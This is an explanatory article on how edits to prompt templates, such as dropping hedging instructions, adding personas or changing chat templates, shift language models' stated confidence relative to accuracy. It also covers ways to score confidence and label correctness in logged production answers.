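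The row for factual questions matters most to a company that marks answers as right or wrong. Dropping the invitation to add caveats lowered the figure from 0.81 to 0.07, so the demand for a straight answer had only 0.07 left to remove. In the travel company's edit, deleting "Say when you are unsure" might therefore cause most of the change, and "without qualifiers" very little. An engineer who deletes that sentence only to save space could get nearly the same effect.

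The factual questions were easy, though, such as who wrote Hamlet or what the boiling point of water is, and there is little to hedge about in the answers unless someone asks for hedging. Models might hedge more on harder questions, so the demand might remove more hedging there. The scores are also rough. A human rater who checked 100 of them gave the same score in 67 cases and was within one point in 92. Each model answered each prompt only once. The demand was in the user's message, and putting it in a system prompt might have a weaker or stronger effect.

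The experiment's larger limitation is that it measured style but not whether the answers were correct. It shows that an instruction can remove hedges from the answers of three companies' models, but not that accuracy stayed the same, so it can't establish that the gap between confidence and accuracy widened.

Prompts can also encourage hedging. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes one that gives the assistant a shy and bashful personality, and another that compares the model to a light bulb that should shine steadily when it is certain and flicker when it isn't. Both call for hedging where the model is uncertain, whereas "without qualifiers" calls for the same wording however uncertain the answer is.

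### Personas, praise and talking to a toaster

Many templates open with a line such as "You are an expert in tax law." In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how such roles affect stated confidence. They had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and estimate how many they would get right. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Roles that specified a race, gender or age also shifted confidence, especially for Llama and Claude, with little effect on the answers.

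This is better evidence than the hedging scores because it includes accuracy. But a model playing a layman may have been estimating how well a layman would do, which is a reasonable way to interpret the prompt. If so, its estimate was wrong only because playing the role didn't make its answers worse. An expert's confidence in the same answers would mislead an assistant's users either way.

Sentences unrelated to the task can also raise a model's stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed short remarks before the question in tests of 30 open models. Some remarks praised the model's last answer, some called it full of mistakes, and others were irrelevant, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy." All three kinds raised stated confidence and weakened its link with token probability.

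Surprisingly, criticism raised the models' reported confidence, which suggests that they were not responding to the content of the remarks. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. In the guessing games described earlier, uninformative clues lowered confidence more often than they raised it.

The same researchers found that sample answers in a template affect the confidence scores models report. Developers often include one or two samples, each with a confidence score, to show the model what format to use. Very high sample scores pushed the models' own scores up, and identical sample scores tended to squeeze them into a narrow range. Changing "Confidence: 5" to "Confidence: 9" in an example could therefore raise a model's scores, even if the developer thinks of the edit as formatting. Asking the models to make their scores reflect their internal probabilities did not significantly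 help.

Some rewordings matter much less. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two requests for confidence, "rate your confidence in the answer between 0 and 1" and one asking the model to give a score with its answer. On 100 questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the scores from the two requests correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Light rewording therefore preserves much of the ranking, but the correlation is weak evidence about the average, because it would be 1 even if the second request had added 0.1 to every score. Sensitivity also varies with training, and *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that models trained on human ratings of their answers are particularly sensitive to prompt wording.

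### Asking for confidence separately from the answer

A template can ask for the answer and the confidence together, or leave the confidence to a separate prompt. Xu and colleagues found that this choice can make a large difference to stated confidence. In the separate version, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer, without answering any. Another prompt collects the answers. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on 100 questions from each of two sets of short factual questions:

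| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, asked together | 31.0% | 87.0% | +56.0 |
| SimpleQA, asked separately | 36.0% | 25.0% | −11.0 |
| NQ-open, asked together | 74.0% | 77.2% | +3.2 |
| NQ-open, asked separately | 74.0% | 75.0% | +1.0 |

On SimpleQA, confidence fell by 62 points and turned severe overconfidence into mild underconfidence. Grouping the questions in tens explains only a little of this. When GPT-4o answered ten questions and then estimated its score in the same prompt, its confidence was still 78%. (The paper gives the separate version a calibration error of 6 points on SimpleQA, which is impossible if the averages in the table are right.)

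The separate request helped most on tasks where models did badly. On expert-level chemistry, it cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 48.5 points to 16.1. On college biology, where Llama 3 70B got 90% right with either method, it raised that model's calibration error from 1.4 points to 17.1. Xu and colleagues warn that the method can cause underconfidence on easy tasks, so a team whose assistant mostly gets easy questions could be worse off using it.

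Miao and Ungar's work offers a possible explanation. When their models only rated their confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26. When the models solved the problem and rated their confidence in the same response, the directions were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. This fits the finding that separate ratings are less inflated, although that finding came from different models and questions.

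### What the chat template adds

A chat template marks who wrote each message in a conversation. It usually comes with the model, and many teams never look at it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models with and without a chat template on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured confidence from the token probabilities of the four options.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Calibration error without | Calibration error with |
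|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 69.1% | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.6% | 79.3% | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.8% | 73.0% | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 82.1% | 83.2% | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.0% | 58.1% | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 74.5% | 22.3 | 24.5 |

With the chat template, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on average and calibration error by 2.7. Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest case, since its accuracy barely changed while its calibration error rose by nearly 5 points. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, had larger effects, raising accuracy by 3.7 points on average and calibration error by 13.1.

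The version with the chat template also used a different opening sentence, so some of the difference in the table may come from that sentence rather than from the markers. The table also reports calibration error, which doesn't show whether confidence or accuracy is higher.

When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, the effect of the template was larger but less consistent. Calibration error rose by 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B, fell by 14 for Llama 3.1 8B and hardly changed for Gemma 3 4B. A figure from one model is therefore not a reliable guide to another, even within a family.

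The chat template matters more when a system asks a model to rate an answer, because the template determines who appears to have written the answer. Moving an answer into the assistant's turn raised stated confidence by the 18 points mentioned earlier when models gave percentages, and by 26.8 points when they chose from a scale of words from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same bias: its confidence rose 11.2 points with percentages and 22.2 with words.

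Only one of the four options in a multiple-choice question can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, the average total ranged from roughly 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. The range fell to about 135% to 243% when the answer was in the user's turn, which is still far too high.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore propose presenting the model's answer as if the user had supplied it, then asking the model how likely the answer is to be correct. This needs no retraining, and it lowered calibration error on MMLU by 17.9 points when the model stated its confidence as a percentage. A developer can add it as a separate call without changing the answer the user sees, so it doesn't restore any hedges missing from that answer.

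The size of the improvement may not carry over to a live assistant. On MMLU, the researchers made each model rate all four options, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong by design. Almost anything that lowers confidence will help on such a set. If an assistant's own answers are right 75% of the time, the same reduction in confidence could leave it underconfident.

Because of this bias, a team can also raise confidence by accident. Suppose a checking step pastes each draft answer into a user message and asks the model for its confidence as a percentage. A developer then tidies the code so that the draft stays in the assistant's turn, where it was first written. The answers stay the same, but the logged confidence is likely to go up.

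### When new wording changes the answers

The edits so far have changed confidence and left accuracy roughly where it was, but wording can also change accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Navigating the Grey Area*. They added one of fifty phrases to each trivia prompt, just before the answer. For example, "What is the capital of France?" became "What is the capital of France? I think it's…" or "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's…", and the model filled in the rest.

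GPT-3 answered less accurately with phrases that expressed certainty than with hedges, averaging 40% against 47% across four question sets. On one set, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Accuracy was lowest with phrases that presupposed the answer was true. On questions about capital cities, it fell to 14% with "We realize it's", while many other phrases led to scores of 100%.

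Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in a popular set of training text, where hedges tended to appear with answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty with questions. A model that follows this pattern may therefore be more likely to produce an answer after a hedge. The effect was smaller in a stronger model. Compared with hedges, phrases like "I'm certain" lowered accuracy by 7.6 points for GPT-3 and 2.9 points for GPT-4.

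These experiments are old, and they put the phrase into the answer itself, whereas a template would give an instruction. But the two are related, because a model that follows the instruction "answer directly" will begin its answers in a more certain tone, which shapes the rest of each answer.

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and looked for phrases in the working that predict a model's confidence and accuracy. Many phrases were strongly linked to confidence but hardly at all to accuracy, which is consistent with confidence depending partly on style. A few phrases, built around words like "wait", were associated with lower confidence and higher accuracy, perhaps because they mark where a model checks its work. An instruction that suppresses these phrases could make a model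 more confident and less accurate.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions preliminary experiments in which instructions that encouraged hedging improved accuracy, so deleting such instructions might lower it. Zhang and colleagues' thirty-model study found that the sample confidence scores in a template affected task performance, although removing the request for confidence altogether left accuracy unchanged. When Miao and Ungar pushed a model's stated confidence while it was also solving the problem, accuracy fell more the harder they pushed. They found a cleaner separation between confidence and accuracy when models only rated their confidence, but the first result is closer to everyday use because a chat assistant normally writes its hedges and its answer together.

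Telling a model to be direct can also turn refusals into guesses. Suppose an assistant with the old template answers 80 out of 100 questions, gets 64 right, and says "I don't know" to the other 20. With the new template, it answers all 100, and 4 of the 20 guesses are right.

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 64 | 68 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 64% | 68% |
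| Accuracy over attempted questions | 80% | 68% |

The edit did not change the model's knowledge, yet one measure of accuracy has risen by 4 points and the other has fallen by 12. On a dashboard that shows the first measure, the edit would look like an improvement, even though the number of wrong answers has doubled.

Accuracy can stay the same even when the answers change. Out of 1,000 questions, an edit might turn 60 right answers into wrong ones and 60 wrong answers into right ones. To separate an effect on wording from an effect on answers, a team has to compare the answers one by one, for instance in a replay, which runs the same stored questions through both templates. If both answers make the same claim and only the hedge is gone, the change is one of expression. If the claims differ, the team needs repeated runs of each template to tell the edit's effect from ordinary variation between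 samples.

### The experiment nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to have removed only the hedging instruction from a prompt template and measured both confidence and accuracy before and after. The closest studies each did part of this. *Demands Are All You Need* varied the demand for directness but didn't check whether the answers were correct. Xu and colleagues checked correctness, but they varied roles and how they asked for a numerical confidence rating, and didn't examine hedges in ordinary prose. Zhou and colleagues varied hedges and measured accuracy, but they supplied the hedges themselves, so the hedges couldn't show how confident the model would have sounded.

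Research habits may explain some of this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) observes that evaluations have generally looked at hedging, stated confidence or refusals to answer separately, often on few models. Kim and Kang point out that studies which change the prompt usually change the answer too, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference in confidence comes from the wording. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did not compare a model told to respond "confidently" with one told to respond "uncertainly". It leaves for future work whether such an instruction would change the model's internal estimate or only the last step, where the model puts that estimate into words.

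If the instruction affects only how the model reports its confidence, the internal estimate is unchanged, and a second prompt might still recover it. If the instruction alters the estimate itself, asking again under the same template would return the same inflated number.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse edit. They took finished answers from five open models and had another model rewrite them with hedges that matched how often similar answers had been correct. Calibration improved by up to 58%, though the original models' knowledge did not change. Language models judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded, so human readers might see a smaller gain. If adding suitable hedges can narrow the gap between an answer's apparent confidence and its likelihood of being correct, removing them should be able to widen it.

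## Scoring the confidence of logged answers

The travel company that deleted "Say when you are unsure" from its template logged answers before and after the edit. To find out whether confidence rose, it needs a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each answer. Any of the four signals can provide one, but some cost more than others, and each can be higher for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

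### Token probabilities

Some providers return token probabilities with the answer, usually as logarithms, so collecting them takes almost no extra work. Suppose the model writes the year 1966 as two tokens, "19" and "66", with log probabilities of −0.1 and −0.4. Their mean is −0.25, and e^−0.25 gives a confidence of 0.78.

Suppose the model writes "The Severn Bridge first opened to traffic in 1966", and the eight extra words are so predictable that their log probabilities are close to zero. The mean over all ten tokens is −0.05 and the confidence is 0.95, although the probability of the year hasn't changed. A prompt edit that asks for complete sentences could raise the score by 17 points in this way. Scoring only the tokens that carry the claim avoids this, but a program then has to find those tokens in every answer.

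A short second call avoids the problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o judge its own trivia answers true or false, then divided the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". This score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78.

That division can change the result. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five question sets, using five prompt templates for each. For token confidence, they compared the raw probability of the chosen answer letter with its share of the probability on all valid letters. Suppose "B" has a raw probability of 0.06, the other valid letters have 0.02 between them, and the remaining 0.92 is on words such as "Let" that would open an explanation.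 The share for "B" is then 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75, far above its raw probability.

Across 125 combinations of model, question set and template, the two definitions gave calibration errors that differed by 14.9 points on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B had an error of 89.1 points by one definition and 6.6 by the other. Part of the difference came from using separate rules to identify the model's answer and to mark it. With a single rule for both, the average difference fell to 11.4 points and the median to 1.7, so the choice of definition has a large effect on only a few combinations. The effect was largest for templates that included sample answers or asked for step-by-step reasoning, both of which are common edits.

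### A stated figure

Asking for a confidence figure along with the answer adds only a few tokens, but it changes the prompt that produces the answer, and users will see the figure unless the application removes it. A follow-up call uses more tokens but doesn't affect the answer. Kumaran used a follow-up prompt that explained what 0, 70 and 100 meant and asked for only a whole number from 0 to 100, which a program then divided by 100.

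Models' preference for multiples of five persists when the scale changes. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of confidence scores on a 0–100 scale, and still 69% to 83% on scales with unusual end points, such as 0 to 73. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, 13,121 of 15,000 scores were 90 or higher, which leaves little room for a template edit to raise them.

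The same study tested whether models act on these figures. In a separate prompt, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and passing scored zero. With a probability p of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above two thirds. A model that is 90% confident should therefore answer. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. Their stated confidence also correlated at only 0.13 with a confidence label they chose from five options, such as "fairly confident" or "mostly guessing".

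Karmakar and Chatterjee found very inflated figures on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. They asked for confidence in a follow-up call, first as a decimal and then, in a separate run, as a percentage:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence minus accuracy, decimal | Stated confidence minus accuracy, percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | +60.0 | +31.6 |
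| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | +60.8 | +70.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | +78.4 | +77.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | +70.7 | +70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | +67.3 | +64.8 |

With the decimal request, stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same questions. Mistral got about a quarter of the questions right but stated about 98% confidence. Stated confidence still exceeded accuracy when the models were asked for percentages instead, but the size of the gap sometimes changed. Llama's gap halved, though only one template produced enough usable percentages for that model.

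These models are small, and they answered hard questions without working through them first. On the four easier question sets, their stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities and sometimes worse. The 60-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of the gap for a large commercial model on routine questions.

### Figures a program cannot read

A stated figure is useful only if a program can extract it from the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee recorded how often theirs could, and for Mistral 7B the rate collapsed under one template:

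| Question set | Affected template, decimal | Affected template, percentage | Template with no explicit instruction, decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.2% | 32.4% | 98.8% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 4.6% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.6% | 10.0% | 99.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 20.6% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 64.2% | 95.2% |

The paper leaves any combination below 80% out of its calibration results and doesn't establish what caused the collapse. One possible cause is that Mistral kept following an instruction in the affected template, "Answer with only the letter of the correct option", which was still in the conversation when the follow-up arrived.

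Missing figures can distort the average as well as shrink the sample. Suppose an assistant states 0.9 for 80 answers and 0.5 for the other 20, for a mean of 0.82. If an edit makes the model express uncertainty in prose instead of giving the 0.5s, the program reads only the 0.9s and the mean rises to 0.90. Teams should therefore log unreadable replies as missing and report their share for each template. Averaging over templates would have made Mistral's rate look like a tolerable 60% to 70%.

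### How the audit's own scorer changed its results

Karmakar and Chatterjee also found a fault in how they had marked answers. Their program counted an answer as correct only if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter. This worked until they used a template that told the models to think step by step. The replies then opened with words such as "Looking" and often gave the letter in the middle of a sentence. Average measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

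The models had mostly answered correctly. A program that searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" measured accuracy at 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to each reply and making the model choose one letter gave 80.8%. If confidence had not changed, a company using the original scorer would have measured a confidence gap about 65 points wider after the edit. It could have corrected the mistake later only if it had kept the full replies.

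Template layout also had a large effect. Moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy for all five main models on both AG News and SST-2, by 6 to 47 points. On the two harder question sets, the effect ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 4. Scoring errors may account for some of these losses. Mistral's accuracy on SST-2 fell to 43.4%, which is worse than guessing between the two labels, and the paper doesn't test whether the scorer failed to recognise some answers.

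Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the template. Among ten models, the correlation between size and sensitivity ranged from −0.24 to +0.47 across the question sets, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a team can't assume that a larger model will be less sensitive to its template.

### Agreement among samples

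For short answers, a program can count how many samples match. Longer answers need a model to compare them. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) generated 20 extra responses to each question and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare each response with every sentence of the original answer. A response scored 0 if it supported the sentence, 1 if it contradicted it, and 0.5 if it did neither. Confidence is 1 minus the average score.

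Suppose 12 of the 20 responses agree with the claim that the Severn Bridge opened in 1966, six give another year and two give no year. The scores add up to 7, so the average is 0.35 and confidence is 0.65. Two human annotators checked 300 such comparisons, and Gemini's judgements matched theirs 98% of the time.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Scoring a three-sentence answer takes 20 more generations and 60 comparisons, so most teams could score only a sample of their traffic. Ten responses may be enough, according to earlier work that Liu and Cohan cite. Even with 20, a single score of 0.65 has a margin of error of about 0.21, though this matters little for an average over many answers.

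The score also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Liu and Cohan generally used 1.0. At temperatures near zero, the model gives almost the same response every time, so agreement approaches 1 however unreliable the answer is. A developer who lowers the temperature to make an assistant more consistent would therefore raise its measured confidence, unless the extra samples are still drawn at the old temperature.

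### Three ways to score one sentence

An answer's wording is the signal of confidence that users see, and the log already contains it. The travel assistant wrote "I think it opened in 1966, but I'm not certain of the year" under the old template and "It opened in 1966" under the new one.

The cheapest method counts words from a list. In a study of how models judge everyday disputes, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 12 hedges, including "might", "perhaps" and "probably", and seven confident words, such as "clearly" and "certainly". The score is

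(confident words − hedges) ÷ total words × 100

The program ignores a listed word if "not", "never" or a similar term appears among the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confident.

Both bridge answers score zero with this list because it contains neither "I think" nor "certain". If the team added "certain" to the confident words without the negation rule, the hedged answer, which has 13 words, would score +7.7 and look more confident than the plain one. The negation rule would bring the score back to zero, which is less wrong but still ignores the doubt. The score falls to −15.4 only when the team lists both "I think" and "not certain" as hedges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their method only partly captures hedges of several words. They also left out texts of fewer than 20 words, which would exclude both bridge answers.

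Word lists that don't account for negation can badly mismeasure confidence. In *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026), one such list counted "never absolutely totally confident" as a strong expression of certainty. The list marked 547 sentences as highly certain, but a language model labeled 223 of them differently, including 135 as hedged.

A longer list of hedging words produces false alarms. The list in *Who Flips?* (2026) includes "but", "while" and "however", and matches them even inside other words. It marks the old bridge answer as hedged only because the answer contains "but", and it would do the same for an answer containing "distribute". Both this list and the one from van Nuenen and Sachdeva include "may" and ignore capitals, so they would count "The ferry runs from May to October" as hedged.

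The next method has a language model rate how decisive an answer sounds. *MetaFaith* breaks a response into separate assertions and has a model score each from 0 to 1. In the hedged bridge answer, a reasonable score for the assertion that the bridge opened in 1966 would be about 0.6. The plain answer should score close to 1. This method handles negation and unfamiliar phrases without a list, but it requires an extra model call per answer.

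Liu and Cohan checked such ratings against average human ratings of 800 texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best of eight models, with a correlation of 0.68, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.55. Gemini's average scores for common hedges were close to people's. It gave "probably" 0.68 where people gave 0.70, and "probably not" 0.33 where people gave 0.25. The method is therefore better suited to averages over many answers than to judging a single answer.

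The rating prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) assigns a decisiveness of 1.0 to a response that avoids the question. If a company averaged these scores over its whole log, every "I don't know" would count as complete confidence, so it has to remove refusals first and count them separately.

The last method scores a phrase by how often answers containing it were correct, regardless of how confident it sounds. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) calculated these scores for seven models on seven question sets. GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set, and 20 of them were correct, so the phrase scores 0.65. With so few answers, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. It is about 30 points for phrases that appear only ten times, the minimum for most of their analysis.

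The travel company could build its own table from answers marked correct or incorrect. In the earlier example, 30 of 50 hedged answers and 45 of 50 plain ones were correct, so the hedged bridge answer would get a confidence score of 0.6 and the plain one 0.9.

| Method | Hedged answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list, without the length limit | 0 | 0 |
| The same list with two hedges added | −15.4 | 0 |
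| Hedges found by the *Who Flips?* list | 1 | 0 |
| Decisiveness rating (illustrative) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Phrase table (from the earlier example) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Only the last two rows are on a scale from 0 to 1, so the word counts can show that hedging fell but can't be used to calculate a confidence gap.

A phrase table also has to come from earlier answers and stay fixed. With the old table, the new template's unhedged answers score 0.9, which gives the gap of +0.15 from the earlier example. If the company rebuilds the table from the new answers, unhedged wording scores 0.75 and the gap disappears. Rebuilding always has this effect, because the score is then the accuracy of the same answers it is compared with.

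### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A fixed table works only if each phrase keeps the same meaning. Liu and colleagues found that the phrases did so fairly well on new questions from the same set, where the tables had an average calibration error of 8.2 points. On other sets, the error rose to 17.7, slightly worse than the 16.6 from asking for a number. The order of the phrases also varied between question sets, with an average correlation of only 0.21.

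Accuracy varies between question sets, though, so a phrase's score could change even if the model always used it at the same level of internal confidence. Liu and Cohan removed this problem by scoring phrases by sample agreement instead of accuracy. Their study covered 13 models and 11 datasets. For each model, they took the average agreement behind a phrase on one set of questions and measured how far it was from the agreement behind individual sentences on other sets.

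The error averaged 0.12 within the same task and 0.20 across tasks, and it was higher across tasks for all 13 models. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. "Probably" may therefore reflect a different level of confidence in an answer about train times than in one about visas, and a company that handles both should check them separately.

The order of the phrases looked more stable than in the earlier study, with correlations of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Much of this stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The presence of a hedge is therefore a more dependable signal than its wording.

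An edit to the system prompt can also change what the phrases mean. Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence, and the phrases became harder to tell apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of the phrase scores, relative to their average, fell from 0.29 to 0.13. All the prompts in the study explicitly asked for hedges, so the phrases in an ordinary assistant's answers may behave differently.

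### What readers infer

None of these scores directly measures how confident an answer seems to the person reading it. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by showing 301 participants questions with a model's answer and explanation, but no confidence scores, and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and from GPT-4o for trivia.

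People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so readers were getting little of the information about reliability available in the models' outputs.

The researchers then varied the responses, opening each with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence rose with each step up in certainty for all three models. The hedged explanations often gave reasons for doubt as well, so the opening phrase may not account for the whole effect.

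Length by itself also affected people's confidence, which was highest with long explanations, lower with short ones and lowest with none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were no better at spotting errors with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with none (0.57). An edit that makes answers longer could therefore make an assistant more convincing without changing its hedges, so a log should include the length of each answer.

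Steyvers and colleagues estimated that matching the wording to the model's token confidence improved both calibration and discrimination. They kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, so no participant used an assistant designed to match them. On the multiple-choice questions, matching did not improve people's own final answers.

Plain statements matter here because a template edit that removes hedges produces more of them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the opening of an AI's answer to a hard question about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. The participants chose to rely on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's", but chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. A scoring method that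 treats plain statements as neutral will therefore miss most of the effect of deleting a hedge.

In another part of that study, people received feedback over 50 rounds. Some saw the AI make five confident errors in the first 20 rounds, after which its wording always indicated correctly whether it was right. They still made the right choice in only 86% of the reliable rounds, compared with 98% for people who had seen five hedged answers that turned out to be correct.

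An assistant can also change how confident people are in their own answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had people answer yes-or-no reasoning questions, state their confidence, and then revise both after seeing a model's answer. Participants began with 66% accuracy and 70% confidence. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's stated confidence.

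The effect was stronger among people who had been less sure of themselves. Their overconfidence grew by 7.0 points when they saw only the answer and by 14.1 when they also saw the confidence figure. Showing the figure did not significantly improve accuracy overall. A company that logs stated confidence should therefore hesitate to display it, at least until it knows the figure is calibrated.

### Keeping scores comparable across templates

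The scoring method should stay the same across template versions. This includes the word list or phrase table, the version of any rating model, the exact wording of any request for a confidence figure, the rule for extracting that figure, and the settings for token probabilities and sampling. If any of these has to change, the team can score stored answers with both the old and new methods to separate the effect of the new scorer from the effect of the template.

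The log should hold two confidence scores for each answer, one for the wording and one from a separate request. The request works best as a fresh prompt that contains only the question and the bare claim, such as "1966". If it continues the original conversation, instructions in the production template can affect the score, and so may hedges in the answer. The drawback of a fresh prompt is that it measures how the model rates the claim in isolation, not how confident the model was under the production template.

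A template edit may change one score and not the other. When the travel company deletes its hedging instruction, the wording score of the bridge answer rises from about 0.6 to 1.0, but the separate figure for "1966" should stay the same. If an edit turns refusals into guesses, the guesses may sound as certain as other answers but have lower separate figures. A company would have to log both scores to detect both edits.

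## Checking which production answers were correct

The travel company now has a confidence score for each logged answer. To calculate a confidence gap, it also needs labels that show whether each answer was correct. A live system rarely has these labels when it answers. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) separates monitoring before a prediction reaches users, when accuracy often can't be calculated, from monitoring afterwards, when labels may arrive.

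### Four sources of labels

Later events show whether some answers were correct. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The hospital can check each prediction two weeks later. If the travel assistant says a visa takes five days, the customer will eventually find out whether that was right, but the company may not. Later events won't show whether other answers, such as the date the Severn Bridge opened, were correct.

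Experts can instead look up the facts for a sample of answers, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), two people independently checked 400 answers, and a third settled their 44 disagreements.

The company can also write a fixed set of questions with known answers and run it through every template. The results are easy to compare because the questions never change, but they measure accuracy on those questions, not on the ones customers ask.

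Model graders can check all production traffic. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes one that costs about $44 per million judgments and typically answers in 0.15 seconds. It was 1.7 points less accurate than GPT-6, which costs 277 times as much. But on prose without a reference answer, every model grader in the study was close to chance and still confident.

| Source | Typical delay | Cost | Coverage |
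|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Days to months | Low if the company already records them | Only answers with an outcome the company can see |
| Expert audit | Hours to days | High for each answer | Any kind of answer, but a small sample |
| Fixed questions | Minutes | High to write, low to rerun | No live traffic |
| Model grader | Seconds | Low | All traffic |

Even when the right answer to a question is known, a correct response can be marked wrong because the reference list may leave out valid wordings. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues found that exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Exact matching would have put accuracy at 48% instead of 82%, adding 34 points to the confidence gap.

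Such errors can also lead a team to adjust confidence scores that didn't need it. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose between a model's stated confidence and adjusted versions of it. They compared the versions by Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The chosen versions scored 0.239 better than the original on exact-match labels but 0.103 worse on human labels. If a system had shown only answers with confidence of at least 0.8, the adjustment would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. The difference was much smaller in a second test on new questions and could have been due to chance.

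### Why complaints are a biased sample

Complaints and thumbs-down clicks cost nothing to collect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) lists user feedback among the manual ways to monitor a system. But a wrong answer leads to a complaint only if the customer notices the mistake and bothers to report it. Customers also complain about answers that are correct but slow, rude or unwelcome.

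Confident wording makes this bias worse if it discourages checking. No published study seems to have measured this in a live assistant, but people in the *Relying on the Unreliable* experiment were far more likely to look up hedged answers than plain ones.

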